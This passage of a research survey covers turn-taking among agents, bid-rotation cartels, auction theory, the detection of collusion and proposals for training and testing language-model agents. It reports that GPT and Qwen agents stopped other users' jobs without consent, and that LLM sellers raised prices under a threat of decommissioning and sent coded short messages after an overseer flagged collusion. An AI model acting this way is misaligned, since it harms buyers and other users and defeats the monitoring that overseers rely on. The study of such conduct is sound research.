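| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents with messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents without messages | 7% | 2% |

Many agents in the larger teams never acted. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Because the score rewards valuable work rather than equal access, it shows that separate agents prioritized badly, but it doesn't show that they failed to take turns.

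A coordinator also has drawbacks. Liang and colleagues point out that a leader makes coordination fast and clear, but the system fails if the leader fails and cannot grow beyond the leader's capacity. The users must also accept the coordinator's authority, which is easier inside one company than among neighbours who each own a Wi-Fi router. On a radio channel, messages to and from the coordinator use some of the airtime it is meant to save.

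A rule that everyone follows can recover most of the benefit. In Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 agents had crowded onto the recovered server and completed only six of a possible eight jobs. The researchers then gave each agent its own random number and told it to use the smaller server if the number was below 0.22 and the recovered one otherwise. Both models followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. They fell short of eight only because the number of agents sent to the smaller server varied by chance.

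The rule had to cover every agent. When it assigned servers to only the low-numbered agents, Haiku groups still improved, to 7.33 jobs, but GPT-6 Luna groups fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of the agents free to choose also went to the smaller server.

Paliskara and colleagues found that a stated order of priority could replace a leader in another test, where four agents had to merge software changes before a deadline. Claude Opus 5 agents left to themselves achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for a coordinator. They reached 97% with both a leader and a stated order, and about the same with the order alone. Someone still had to choose the order, though it did not have to be enforced in every round.

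## When does rotation among sellers or bidders harm buyers?

Taking turns harms buyers when it replaces competition for their business. When two suppliers go after the same contract, each has to cut its price, and the buyer benefits. If they take turns instead, they avoid cutting their prices and the buyer pays more. Radios sharing a channel are different, because two transmissions at once collide, which wastes the slot and benefits nobody.

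### Two suppliers and ten contracts

Suppose a town awards a road-repair contract every month to the lowest bidder and will pay at most 120. Suppliers A and B can each do the work for 80. If they compete, each has reason to undercut any price above 80, so the town pays about 80. In bid rotation, they agree in advance whose turn it is to win. In odd months A bids 119 and B bids 120 to lose, and in even months they swap.

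| | Town pays for ten contracts | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | about 800 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Bid rotation | 1,190 | 195 | 195 |

A deliberately losing bid, called a cover bid, makes it look as if the suppliers competed. The loser gets the next contract in return, so no money has to change hands. This helps the suppliers avoid detection because side payments leave a paper trail, as Vergote notes in *Collusion in repeated auctions*.

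In the Battle of the Sexes, a player who broke the order of turns got nothing, but here the supplier due to lose could take the contract by bidding 118. Suppose the other supplier would then compete for every later contract, leaving both with no further profit. Cheating brings one contract's profit now, while waiting brings the same profit next month and every second month after that. Waiting is worth more if the discount factor δ is at least 0.62, a condition that is easily met if the town is likely to keep awarding contracts.

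In the 1950s, American makers of heavy electrical equipment rotated bids in this way. Time's *The Great Conspiracy* describes their "phase of the moon" system, which set when each firm would bid high and when it would take its turn at the low bid. Like the calendar in the earlier example, the moon was a signal everyone could see, but the firms also met in person. The Ohio Attorney General's *The Legal Side of the Moon* (2017) counts 25 meetings between November 1958 and October 1959 among General Electric, Westinghouse, I-T-E Circuit Breaker, Allis-Chalmers and Federal Pacific. Executives met in hotels under assumed names and used code numbers for their companies, according to Time's *Best Way Out*.

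*Rigged Prices*, a 1961 report in the newspaper archive Papers Past, says that a judge fined 29 companies and 44 executives a total of $1,924,500 and that seven officials went to jail. The firms had also fixed prices and divided up markets, so the penalties were not for rotation alone.

### How well a cartel can do by taking turns

Strict rotation can reduce a cartel's total profit, because the firm whose turn it is may not be the one that would gain most from winning. Economists usually study this problem in auctions where the bidders are buyers and collusion harms the seller. The same logic applies to suppliers, with high and low prices reversed.

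Suppose two bidders meet in a long series of auctions. In each auction, a bidder's value for the item is a new random number between 0 and 1, which only that bidder knows. The seller accepts any price. If the bidders take turns winning and pay nothing, each wins half the auctions. The items they win are worth 0.5 on average, so each bidder gains an average of 0.25 per auction. They would do better if the bidder who valued the item more always won. The higher of the two values averages two thirds, so each would gain an average of 0.33 per auction.

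But if bidders only had to say how much they valued the item, both would exaggerate. *Bidding Rings in Repeated Auctions* (Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn, 1999) reports McAfee and McMillan's finding that, without side payments, private information prevents bidders from doing better than rotation.

That result applies to schemes that treat each auction separately. Aoyagi (2003), in *Bid Rotation and Collusion in Repeated Auctions*, showed that bidders can pay for a win with future turns instead of money. The scheme works as follows:

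1. Before each auction, both bidders report their values to a coordinator.
2. The coordinator tells the bidder with the higher report to bid the reserve price, the lowest price the seller accepts, and tells the other to stay out.
3. After the auction, the winner may enter a penalty period in which the other bidder has priority for a fixed number of auctions. The higher the winner's report, the more likely this is.
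4. After the penalty period, the bidders return to step 1.
5. If either bidder disobeys an instruction, they compete from then on.

An exaggerated report now has a price, because it makes losing later turns more likely. Vergote proposes a simpler version in which the penalty lasts for only one auction. For very patient bidders, it closes one third of the gap between strict rotation and the ideal, across a broad class of value distributions. In this example, the averages per auction are:

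| Arrangement | Each bidder gains | Share of the ideal | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.17 | 50% | 0.33 |
| Strict rotation | 0.25 | 75% | 0 |
| Vergote's scheme, very patient bidders | 0.28 | 83% | 0 |
| Aoyagi's scheme | 0.30 | 89% | 0 |
| Higher value always wins | 0.33 | 100% | 0 |

The bidders have to be patient. Under strict rotation, a bidder is most tempted to cheat when it values the item at 1 but has to sit out. Cheating brings 1 now and 0.17 in each later auction, because the bidders then compete. Waiting brings an average of 0.5 in every second auction. Waiting is better only if δ is at least 0.91. Aoyagi's scheme works in this example if δ is 0.95 or more.

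The seller can limit the damage by setting a reserve price. At a reserve of 0.5, the item sells under Aoyagi's scheme whenever at least one bidder values it at more than 0.5, which happens in 75% of auctions. The seller then receives 0.375 on average, compared with 0.417 if the bidders compete at the same reserve. A town can protect itself in a similar way by setting a maximum price for a contract, so rotation costs buyers most when they know little about what the work should cost.

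### Rotation without communication

Bidders can follow a fixed order without talking, but Aoyagi's scheme requires them to report their values. Aoyagi shows that their bids can replace these reports if the seller announces the winner and the winning bid. Each bidder bids slightly above the reserve price, adding more if they value the item more. The winning bid then reveals the winner's value, which determines how likely a penalty period is. These additions can be tiny, so in this example the bidders can earn almost as much as they would by talking. A seller that publishes winning bids, perhaps for transparency, gives the cartel a way to communicate.

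Hopenhayn and Skrzypacz (2001), in *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions*, found that bidders who don't communicate and observe only limited information about past auctions can still earn more than they would by rotating, but not all the possible profit. The shortfall shrinks as the number of bidders grows, and very large cartels can come close to the maximum. Rachmilevitch (2013), in *Endogenous bid rotation in repeated auctions*, found a scheme that lets two bidders earn more than they would under strict rotation, without communication, side payments or a shared random signal.

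These results describe equilibria but don't explain how bidders would find them. Bidders who can't communicate must also break the symmetry among themselves. In *Modeling tacit collusion in auctions*, bidders see only who won in the past, so their strategies cannot single out a bidder who has never won. This limits what impatient bidders can achieve through collusion, but patient bidders can overcome the limit.

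### Brands that take turns at discounts

Firms can also take turns cutting prices. Lal's 1990 model in *Price Promotions*, which Kang adapted for the Qwen agents, has three firms, two of them national brands. Some shoppers are loyal to one brand, and others switch to whatever is cheapest. If there are enough switchers and the firms are patient, the two national brands can alternate promotions in equilibrium and so share the cost of defending their market. One discounts to keep the third firm from winning the switchers, while the other sells at full price to its loyal customers.

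This rotation is implicit collusion in the model, but its effect on buyers is mixed. Customers who switch between brands can always find one national brand on promotion, while loyal customers pay full price whenever the other brand is on promotion.

Lal offered the model as a possible explanation for promotions in some industries, particularly beverages. Later evidence does not support alternation as the general rule. *Game Theory and Empirical Generalizations Concerning Competitive Promotions* found that competitors' promotions are independent of one another across a variety of product markets. If two brands alternated, each would be less likely to run a promotion while the other was running one.

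### Language models as sellers

Experiments show that language models sometimes set prices above the competitive level, but not that they take turns. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market with five sellers and five buyers, all run by language models. Each seller could sell one lot of metal per round, which cost the seller $80, and each buyer valued a lot at $100. In each of 30 rounds, sellers named asking prices, buyers made bids, and software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. Agrawal and colleagues took $90, halfway between cost and value, as the competitive price.

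In most conditions, sellers could send messages to one another. Some also had an overseer that checked their messages for collusion, or a note from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if they did not keep healthy profit margins. The main results with GPT-4.1 were:

| Condition | Average trade price | 95% confidence interval | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $86.18–$89.69 | $613 |
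| Messages | $90.52 | $88.06–$92.87 | $451 |
| Messages, overseer | $86.24 | $85.15–$87.30 | $365 |
| Messages, threat | $96.26 | $95.84–$96.60 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and threat | $96.16 | $95.65–$96.55 | $450 |

Messages led sellers to ask for higher and more similar prices. The evidence that buyers paid more is weaker, because the confidence intervals with and without messages overlap. The threat raised prices much more, and the overseer did little to counter it. But a seller under threat had its own reason to hold out for a high price, so the higher prices don't prove that the sellers colluded.

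After the overseer detected collusion, the software limited messages to five characters. Some sellers then sent the word "wait" or symbols such as a downward arrow, which may have meant "lower your price".

The sellers were unsuccessful as a cartel. Together they would have earned $1,500 if all five had sold one lot at $90 in every round, but they lost many sales by asking too much. They also did not need to take turns, because there was a buyer for every seller in every round.

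In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026), households traded electricity in repeated auctions. When language models ran all the agents, sellers pushed prices above the Nash equilibrium, and their share of the gains was still growing when the experiment ended. This shows that sellers had an advantage as a group, but not that they took turns.

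Agrawal and colleagues also describe an experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to produce, and the price of each good fell as total output rose. The firms came to divide the markets by specialising in different goods, which raised prices by 25%. Agrawal and colleagues credit this result to a paper on secret messages between AI agents, but their reference list includes a 2024 paper by Lin and colleagues whose title fits the experiment much better.

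Dividing a market is different from rotating within it. Suppose that firms A and B could both supply schools and hospitals:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market division: schools | A | A | A | A |
| Market division: hospitals | B | B | B | B |
| Rotation: schools | A | B | A | B |
| Rotation: hospitals | B | A | B | A |

Under both rotation and market division, buyers face only one serious supplier each year. Market division may be easier for agents to learn because neither firm has to wait for a turn or remember who won last. Rotation also works when there is only one market to share.

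Language models can therefore specialise, but this doesn't show that they would alternate. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) studied a more relevant setting in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, where models bid in repeated auctions. They prompted the models to seek long-run profit and gave them data on past auctions and notes from an earlier copy of the model. A bidder could use such notes to record whose turn was next, but no study appears to have tested directly whether language models rotate bids.

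### How investigators detect rotation

A regular pattern of winners is a warning sign of collusion, but firms with limited capacity can produce the same pattern while competing. Suppose a firm with no other work usually bids about 90 for a contract, while a busy firm bids about 100 because it would have to pay overtime. Estimates are imprecise, so each bid is equally likely to fall anywhere within 10 of its usual level. When one firm is busy with the last contract and the other is idle, the idle firm wins 88% of the time, so the two firms will alternate most of the time without any agreement.

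Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, separate the two explanations by looking at auctions where the two lowest bids nearly tie. In the example, both bids might be near 95 because the idle firm estimated high and the busy firm low. If the firms are competing, either bid is about equally likely to be the lower one, so the busy firm should win about half of these close auctions. In a cartel, the winner is the firm whose turn it is, even if the bids are only a dollar apart.

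| | Idle firm wins, all auctions | Idle firm wins, near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| Competition with limited capacity | 88% | 50% |
| Bid rotation | 100% | 100% |

The test therefore compares the backlogs (recently won work) of firms that barely won and firms that barely lost. If firms are competing, the difference should vanish as the bids get closer, but if they are rotating, the winners should still have smaller backlogs.

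Kawai and colleagues checked the approach on auctions for school milk in Ohio, where dairies had admitted agreeing not to undercut whichever firm had served a district the year before. Because the dairies divided the market this way, the researchers compared bidders by who had held the contract before, instead of by backlog. When all the bidders in an auction were implicated, narrow winners were much more likely than narrow losers to be the previous supplier. The difference was not significant when none were implicated, even though that sample was more than ten times as large.

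They then applied the test to municipal contracts in the Tohoku region of Japan, where nobody had prosecuted the firms. Firms that narrowly won had smaller backlogs than firms that narrowly lost, which suggests rotation. The difference appeared mainly in auctions with high bids, as one would expect if a cartel were raising prices.

In *A Study of Bid-rigging in Procurement Auctions*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto (2022) found the same sign of rotation in Indonesian public works auctions from 2004 to 2008. They estimate that at least 3% of nearly tied auctions were not competitive, and at least 5% of nearly tied auctions run electronically. The test found no significant evidence of collusion in Georgia, Mongolia, Malta or California. Collusion may still have occurred there, because the test detects only cartels that rotate, and only in auctions with close bids. A cartel could avoid detection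 by placing its cover bids well above the winning bid, although other tests look for unusually large gaps between the winning bid and the rest.

Many public records list only the bidders and the winner. Villamil and Kertész (2026), in *Recurrent losers*, used such records for 200,065 public works contracts in the Philippines to find pairs in which one firm beat the other more often than it would if every bidder had an equal chance. In one district, two firms entered 145 of the same tenders and each won almost half, so other firms won very few. The two may have been taking turns while other firms submitted cover bids, or they may have been the strongest firms. The totals don't show whether their wins alternated. Villamil and Kertész stress that differences in cost or capacity can explain such patterns, so the method can only suggest where to investigate.

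Scores for turn-taking can't identify a cartel either, because they measure only the players' outcomes. The two road-repair suppliers would score almost 1 on efficiency and exactly 1 on fairness and CALT, like two radios sharing a channel perfectly. None of these scores includes the town's extra 390. An agent that learns to hold back after a win and claim the next turn could use the same skill to share a channel fairly or to keep prices high. No study appears to have tested whether a model trained to take turns on a shared resource would also do so when bidding against a competitor.

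## How could turn-taking be trained and tested in language-model agents?

Researchers have trained language models to share a radio channel and to play Chicken, but no study appears to have trained them to take turns and then checked whether they do. The simplest approach would be reinforcement learning in self-play, in which two copies of a model play many games and training makes the moves that earned more points more likely. But this method rewards any efficient equilibrium, including one in which the same agent always gets the better role.

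### What self-play rewards

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of agents on repeated Chicken. Both started as the same small model, Gemma 2 2B, and each learned to maximise its own points over games of 20 rounds. If both swerved, each got 2 points. If only one swerved, it got 1 and the other got 3. If neither did, they crashed and each lost 5.

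In all ten training runs, one agent ended up going straight and the other swerving. The agent that went straight got about 3 per round and the other about 1. Which agent went straight differed between runs, so each averaged 2.00 over the ten runs, and that average does not show the inequality within each run. Alternating would have given each agent 2, no more than if both always swerved, so the pair had little reason to learn to alternate. A higher payoff for going straight would not necessarily have helped, because the agent that went straight would still have earned more by always doing so than by taking turns.

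Small differences between the agents before training could decide who won. In a follow-up, one agent also saw a running count of past outcomes, and it won 80% of the runs when both agents used the letters S and G for their actions. When the other agent's letters were changed to N and M, the agent that saw the count lost every run. The new letters had changed how often the other agent went straight before training, and training made that early advantage permanent.

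Self-play can also produce conventions that fail with strangers. Suppose three pairs learn the Battle of the Sexes separately, with payoffs of 10 and 7. In one pair, player 1 gets its favourite in odd rounds and player 2 in even rounds. Another pair does the reverse, and in the third, player 1 always gets its favourite. If agents from different pairs then meet and keep to what they learned, their combined points per round are:

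| | Player 1 first | Player 2 first | Always player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 first** | 17 | 0 | 8.5 |
| **Player 2 first** | 0 | 17 | 8.5 |
| **Always player 1** | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17 |

*ConventionPlay* (2026) uses a table like this, called a cross-play matrix, to identify which agents share a convention. The self-play scores on the diagonal are all 17, so they don't show that the third convention is unfair or that the first two clash.

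Trained agents can lose as much when they change partners. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports results from *Overcooked*, a video game in which players prepare meals together in a small kitchen. A team trained with MAPPO, a standard method, scored 18.5 together but only 3.0 with ten unfamiliar partners. A team trained with Disco103, another learning rule, scored 2.8 together and 10.0 with the unfamiliar partners. A developer who compared only the scores from playing together would have picked the agents that did worse with unfamiliar partners.

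*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes the same problem in the card game Hanabi and a remedy called Other-Play, which removes conventions, such as "player 1 goes first", that are based on arbitrary symmetries. If the training program numbered each agent independently at random, both agents would be labelled player 1 in some games and would collide. They would have to learn a rule that works without numbers, such as randomising until their moves differ.

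Separately trained agents do not always clash. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five separate training runs did about as well with one another as with partners from their own run. Developers therefore need to measure cross-play (how well separately trained agents do together) for each task.

### What training has achieved so far

The closest work to turn-taking on a shared resource is *LLM4MAC* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2025), which trained a small language model, Flan-T5 base, to manage a radio channel. Two to five devices sent data packets to a base station over 24 time slots. If two transmitted at once, their packets collided. The model chose the devices' transmissions and the short control messages between them and the station. It gained 1.5 points for each new packet that arrived and lost 1.5 for deleting a packet that had not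 yet arrived.

After 3,000 rounds of training, the model delivered more packets than a hand-designed protocol and several other learning methods, regardless of the number of devices. Without labels identifying which device the model was acting for, throughput fell by 22.5% with two devices and by about half with five.

These results show that training can teach a language model to avoid collisions, but they don't show that the model shares the channel fairly. Each device produced a packet in 48% of slots, so the five devices together produced an average of 2.4 packets per slot for a channel that could carry one. Two devices produced 0.96 packets per slot, so the model could have ignored the other three and lost very little reward. The model also made the decisions for every device from the base station, so separate agents never had to agree on whose turn it was.

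A later system, described in Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), *LLM-Empowered Agentic MAC Protocols*, gives the devices more independence. The base station sends out a plan, and each device decides whether to follow it. The reward teaches devices to keep to an assigned schedule, because a device earns more when more of its transmissions succeed and when its choices match the plan. Fairness is one of the system's stated aims, but it is not part of a device's reward. Throughput was up to 81% higher than with a rule-based method.

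In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) fine-tuned a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, on single-round games. They rewarded correct answers to questions about the game, such as the best reply to a given move, and trained the model to prefer joint outcomes that were equilibria. In Chicken, the goal was for one player to swerve and the other to go straight.

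Chicken remained difficult after fine-tuning, even when the players could exchange several rounds of messages. Their messages made sense, but the players still failed to choose different moves. They reached the goal reliably only when another fine-tuned model, acting as a game designer, added statements to their prompts.

Huh and Mohapatra then paired players from separate training runs, and trained players with untrained ones. With two rounds of messages and the designer's statements, both kinds of pair reached the goal in Chicken. This is encouraging for play with strangers, but the statements may explain much of this success, since both partners received them. The players also had no later round in which to swap roles. In games with several equilibria, the trained players tended to settle on the same one each time. In a repeated game, this would leave one player permanently in the worse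 role.

Training can improve how models form conventions during an interaction. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) found that off-the-shelf models, unlike people, did not shorten their descriptions when they referred to the same things repeatedly. Further training made their messages shorter and more consistent. These conventions concern wording, and neither partner gives anything up by adopting them.

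### What other training methods would teach

Rewarding the group would not be enough to produce turns. With payoffs of 10 and 7, three ways of sharing ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes would earn these rewards:

| Schedule | Both players' points | Lower player's points over ten rounds | Lower player's points over two rounds, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player always has the better role | 170 | 70 | 14 |
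| They swap once, after five rounds | 170 | 85 | 14.3 |
| They alternate | 170 | 85 | 17 |

A reward based on total points is the same for all three schedules. Rewarding the lower player's total over the whole game rules out a permanent winner but allows long waits. The reward in the last column is based on the lower player's points in every pair of consecutive rounds, and only alternation gets the highest reward. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's penalty for falling behind over two rounds, which helped simple learners, follows the same principle. No study appears to have used such a reward to teach language models to alternate.

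A group reward can also make an agent easy to exploit. Garcia Segura and colleagues tried rewarding one agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma for both players' points. In the resulting equilibrium, that agent cooperated and its partner defected.

Training against varied partners would teach an agent to work out what kind of partner it has. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs. Each program had its own randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each outcome of the previous round. The learners came to cooperate, but they ended up defecting when they trained only against another learner or when the researchers told them who their partner was.

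Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps, which they also tested separately. First, training with varied partners teaches an agent to adapt during a game. Second, an agent that adapts can be pushed into giving way, and a new agent trained against it learned to push it that way. Third, when two agents that had learned to push in this way trained against each other, their pressure on each other moved both towards cooperation.

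It is unknown whether this pressure would lead to turn-taking in the Battle of the Sexes, since one agent might give way for good. The random partners would also offer few examples of turn-taking. To alternate reliably, a partner must almost always swap roles after each of the two unequal outcomes. If each probability of swapping is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, only 1% of partners would swap at least 90% of the time after each outcome, so a trainer would have to add turn-takers deliberately.

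*ConventionPlay* trains agents with partners that each know one convention and partners that can switch between several. With the adaptive partners, the trained agent kept signalling a more valuable convention instead of immediately following its partner, and did better than agents trained in other ways. The same method could train agents to act much like the teachers in the fishing experiment, who gave way first to show their partners the pattern.

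Other methods take into account that the partner is learning too. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning made several language models greedy in three games where individual and group interests conflict. They then used a method called Advantage Alignment. An "advantage" is how much better a move turned out than expected. Leaving out the discounting of earlier and later rounds, the method gives each move this weight:

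own advantage now + β × partner's advantage now × sum of own past advantages

A move with a positive weight becomes more likely, and β (beta) sets how much the partner's result counts. Suppose β is 1 and a move loses an agent 1 point and gains its partner 3. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the weight is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, so the agent learns to help. If they add up to −2, the weight is −1 + 3 × (−2) = −7, so it learns not to.

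The models that Piche and colleagues trained this way earned more together and resisted greedy partners. Training requires both agents' results, but using the finished model does not. The researchers also had the models play against earlier versions of themselves, so that they wouldn't adapt only to their latest copies.

The weighting seems suited to turn-taking because it encourages an agent to give way after doing well and to insist after doing badly. Piche and colleagues did not test it on a game of turns, but their Trust-and-Split game comes close. In each round, two agents divide coins that are worth more to one of them, and the pair earns most if that agent gets the coins. Each agent privately receives a rock-paper-scissors hand, and the two hands determine how much the coins are worth to each. Whose turn it is therefore depends on chance, and the agents have to tell each other the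 truth about their hands.

An agent that anticipates how its partner learns can also use that ability to dominate. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a "shaper" that played five games in a row with an ordinary learner and updated itself only after the last one, when the learner had already adapted several times. In Chicken, the shaper quickly stopped swerving, and the learner learned to swerve every time. The shaper averaged 2.98 points per round and the learner 1.01. Developers who want agents to take turns would have to train both agents as shapers and test them with partners that learn differently.

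### Learning from human play

Imitation would teach models what people do, including how they fight over the better role. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, provide evidence on which models to start from. They compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model, trained only to continue text, and an aligned version of it, trained further to give responses that people prefer. They showed both models the history of a game and measured how well the probabilities each model gave to the next move matched what a person had done.

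One study compared the predictions of base and aligned models. For repeated games, it used Akata and colleagues' records of people playing the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-4. After excluding pairs that gave unreliable or uninformative predictions, the base model predicted better in 81 cases and the aligned model in 13. In single-round games, the aligned models predicted better, for example in 48 of 71 comparisons in Chicken.

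Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment shifts a model's predictions towards how people are supposed to behave. Those predictions are accurate for a single round of a textbook game, but not once players start to reward and punish each other. If this explanation is right, a developer who wants an agent to imitate human turn-taking should probably start with a base model.

But the study measured prediction, and a model that predicts people well may not play like them. The 81 to 13 result combines both repeated games, so the advantage in the Battle of the Sexes alone could be larger or smaller. The people in these records were also playing with GPT-4, which was poor at taking turns. Records of two people playing each other would contain more examples of turn-taking, but in the earlier experiments without communication, roughly a third to four fifths of the pairs never took turns. Trainers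 would have to select the successful pairs, preferably including some that recovered from a missed turn.

### A proposed test

Judging any of these methods requires a test that distinguishes turn-taking from similar behaviour. Nobody has run the test proposed here, and its numbers are only examples.

For pairs, it uses the server game with a heavy job worth 7, the version in which alternation beats the compromise. As before, two light jobs earn 3 each, a light job beside a heavy one earns 1, and two heavy jobs earn nothing:

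| Pattern | Agent 1, per round | Agent 2, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 4 | 4 |
| Both always light | 3 | 3 |
| Both toss coins | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Both switch together | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Agent 1 always heavy | 7 | 1 |

Groups of three, five and ten agents would compete for one slot. An agent that claims the slot alone gets 12 points. If several claim it, they each get 0, and any agent that holds back gets 1. Earning a point for holding back gives every agent a reason to wait its turn. In a group of ten, rotation gives each agent an average of 2.1 points per round, compared with 1 if everyone always holds back.

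The prompt would use neutral letters and no role names, because labels can change how models play. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports that three larger models cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but only 36% to 52% of the time when the same actions were called "Circle" and "Square".

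They also had four models play 50 rounds of the Battle of the Sexes. When the prompt asked only for an action, three of the models, each playing against a copy of itself, chose player A's favourite event in essentially every round, although player B's prompt showed that the other event gave B a higher payoff. In 11 of the 12 combinations of different models, the pair also mostly chose player A's favourite. These pairs coordinated without taking turns, but it is unclear why they settled on player A's favourite, because it was also the first action listed.

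The test would shuffle the order of the actions separately for each agent. It would also change which letter means "heavy" every round and list past choices by job rather than by letter. An agent that only avoids its last letter would then pick its job at random. Agents in larger groups need to recognise one another, so each would get a random name that changes between games. Running pairs with and without these names would show whether agents fail to break the tie or fail to keep taking turns afterwards.

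Agents should not know which round is last. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tosses a weighted coin after each round to decide whether the game continues. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* instead sets a limit of ten rounds and tells the agents only that the number of rounds is unknown. The coin is more realistic, but it can end a game before a pattern appears. With a continuation probability of 0.95, games average 20 rounds, but only 38% last that long. The test could draw a set of game lengths in advance, drop any too short for three full rotations, and use the same set for every model.

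**Partners.** Each model would play copies of itself, other models and scripted programs. Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition was much less effective at sustaining cooperation when partners varied, so success with copies is not enough. The scripted programs make it possible to score four abilities separately:

| Ability | Situation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Two models start with no history | Share of games with six perfect turns in a row, and when they begin |
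| Maintenance | The prompt already shows ten perfect turns, and the partner continues them | Share of the next ten rounds in which the model keeps to its turns |
| Repair | The partner misses one turn, or insists for four rounds and then returns to the turns | Rounds until the turns resume |
| Exploitation | The partner alternates whatever happens | Share of the partner's turns that the model takes when doing so pays, minus the share when it does not |

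Researchers can give a model a ready-made history in which the players already take turns, then test whether it keeps up a rotation that it would not have found on its own. If agents keep private notes, the notes have to match that history.

The exploitation score needs a second version of the game, in which two heavy jobs earn 2 each instead of nothing. Against a partner that always alternates, a model that always submits heavy jobs averages 4.5 in this version, compared with 4 for taking turns, and its partner falls to 1.5. In the original version, the same behaviour averages only 3.5. A model that takes its partner's turns mainly in the second version, where doing so earns it more, is exploiting its partner. If it takes them equally often in both versions, it is probably making mistakes or following a habit.

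Researchers could ask a model to write its turn-taking rule as a program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models submitted programs that played the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game. A tester could run a turn-taking program through all 1,024 possible histories of five rounds and see how it responds to every mistake. The model might still play differently when it chooses its moves directly.

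**Chance.** Two agents that toss fair coins make different moves in the first round with probability 1/2. To alternate from then on, both must make one particular move in every later round, which has probability 1/4 each time. The chance of perfect alternation is therefore:

- over three rounds, 1/2 × (1/4)² = 1/32, or about 3%
- over ten rounds, 1/2 × (1/4)⁹, or about 2 in a million

These figures apply to a stretch chosen in advance. If researchers look for three perfect turns in a row anywhere in a 20-round game, coin-tossers will produce them about 37% of the time. Six in a row occur in less than 1% of such games, so the discovery score requires six.

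In larger groups, the required number of rounds has to change. If each of *n* agents claims the slot with probability 1/*n*, the chance that every agent gets it alone exactly once in the first *n* rounds is:

| Agents | Chance of one perfect cycle |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 3 in 100 million |

A single cycle of turns would be strong evidence against chance in a group of ten but almost none in a pair. In either case, it would not show that the agents keep to the order, so groups should complete at least two identical cycles. Researchers could then use the alternation metrics to score the whole game against a random baseline for that game.

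Random choice is also too weak a baseline for models with strong habits. Two agents that start at random and then switch jobs every round will alternate perfectly in half of all games, however long, without reacting to each other. The test should therefore include a history in which both agents have chosen the same job each round and switched at the same time. An agent that can coordinate turns has to break this pattern, while one that switches out of habit will keep colliding.

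The last condition tests whether a model still takes turns when doing so harms someone else. The agents' payoffs stay the same, but the agents are now suppliers bidding for a buyer's contracts, and the prompt states that the buyer pays more when they take turns. Researchers would compare how often a model rotates here and on the shared server, both with and without an instruction to maximise its points. They would also need a control in which the buyer has asked two suppliers to alternate at a fixed price. Without it, they could mistake a model that avoids rotation whenever it reads the word "bid" for one that recognises the harm.
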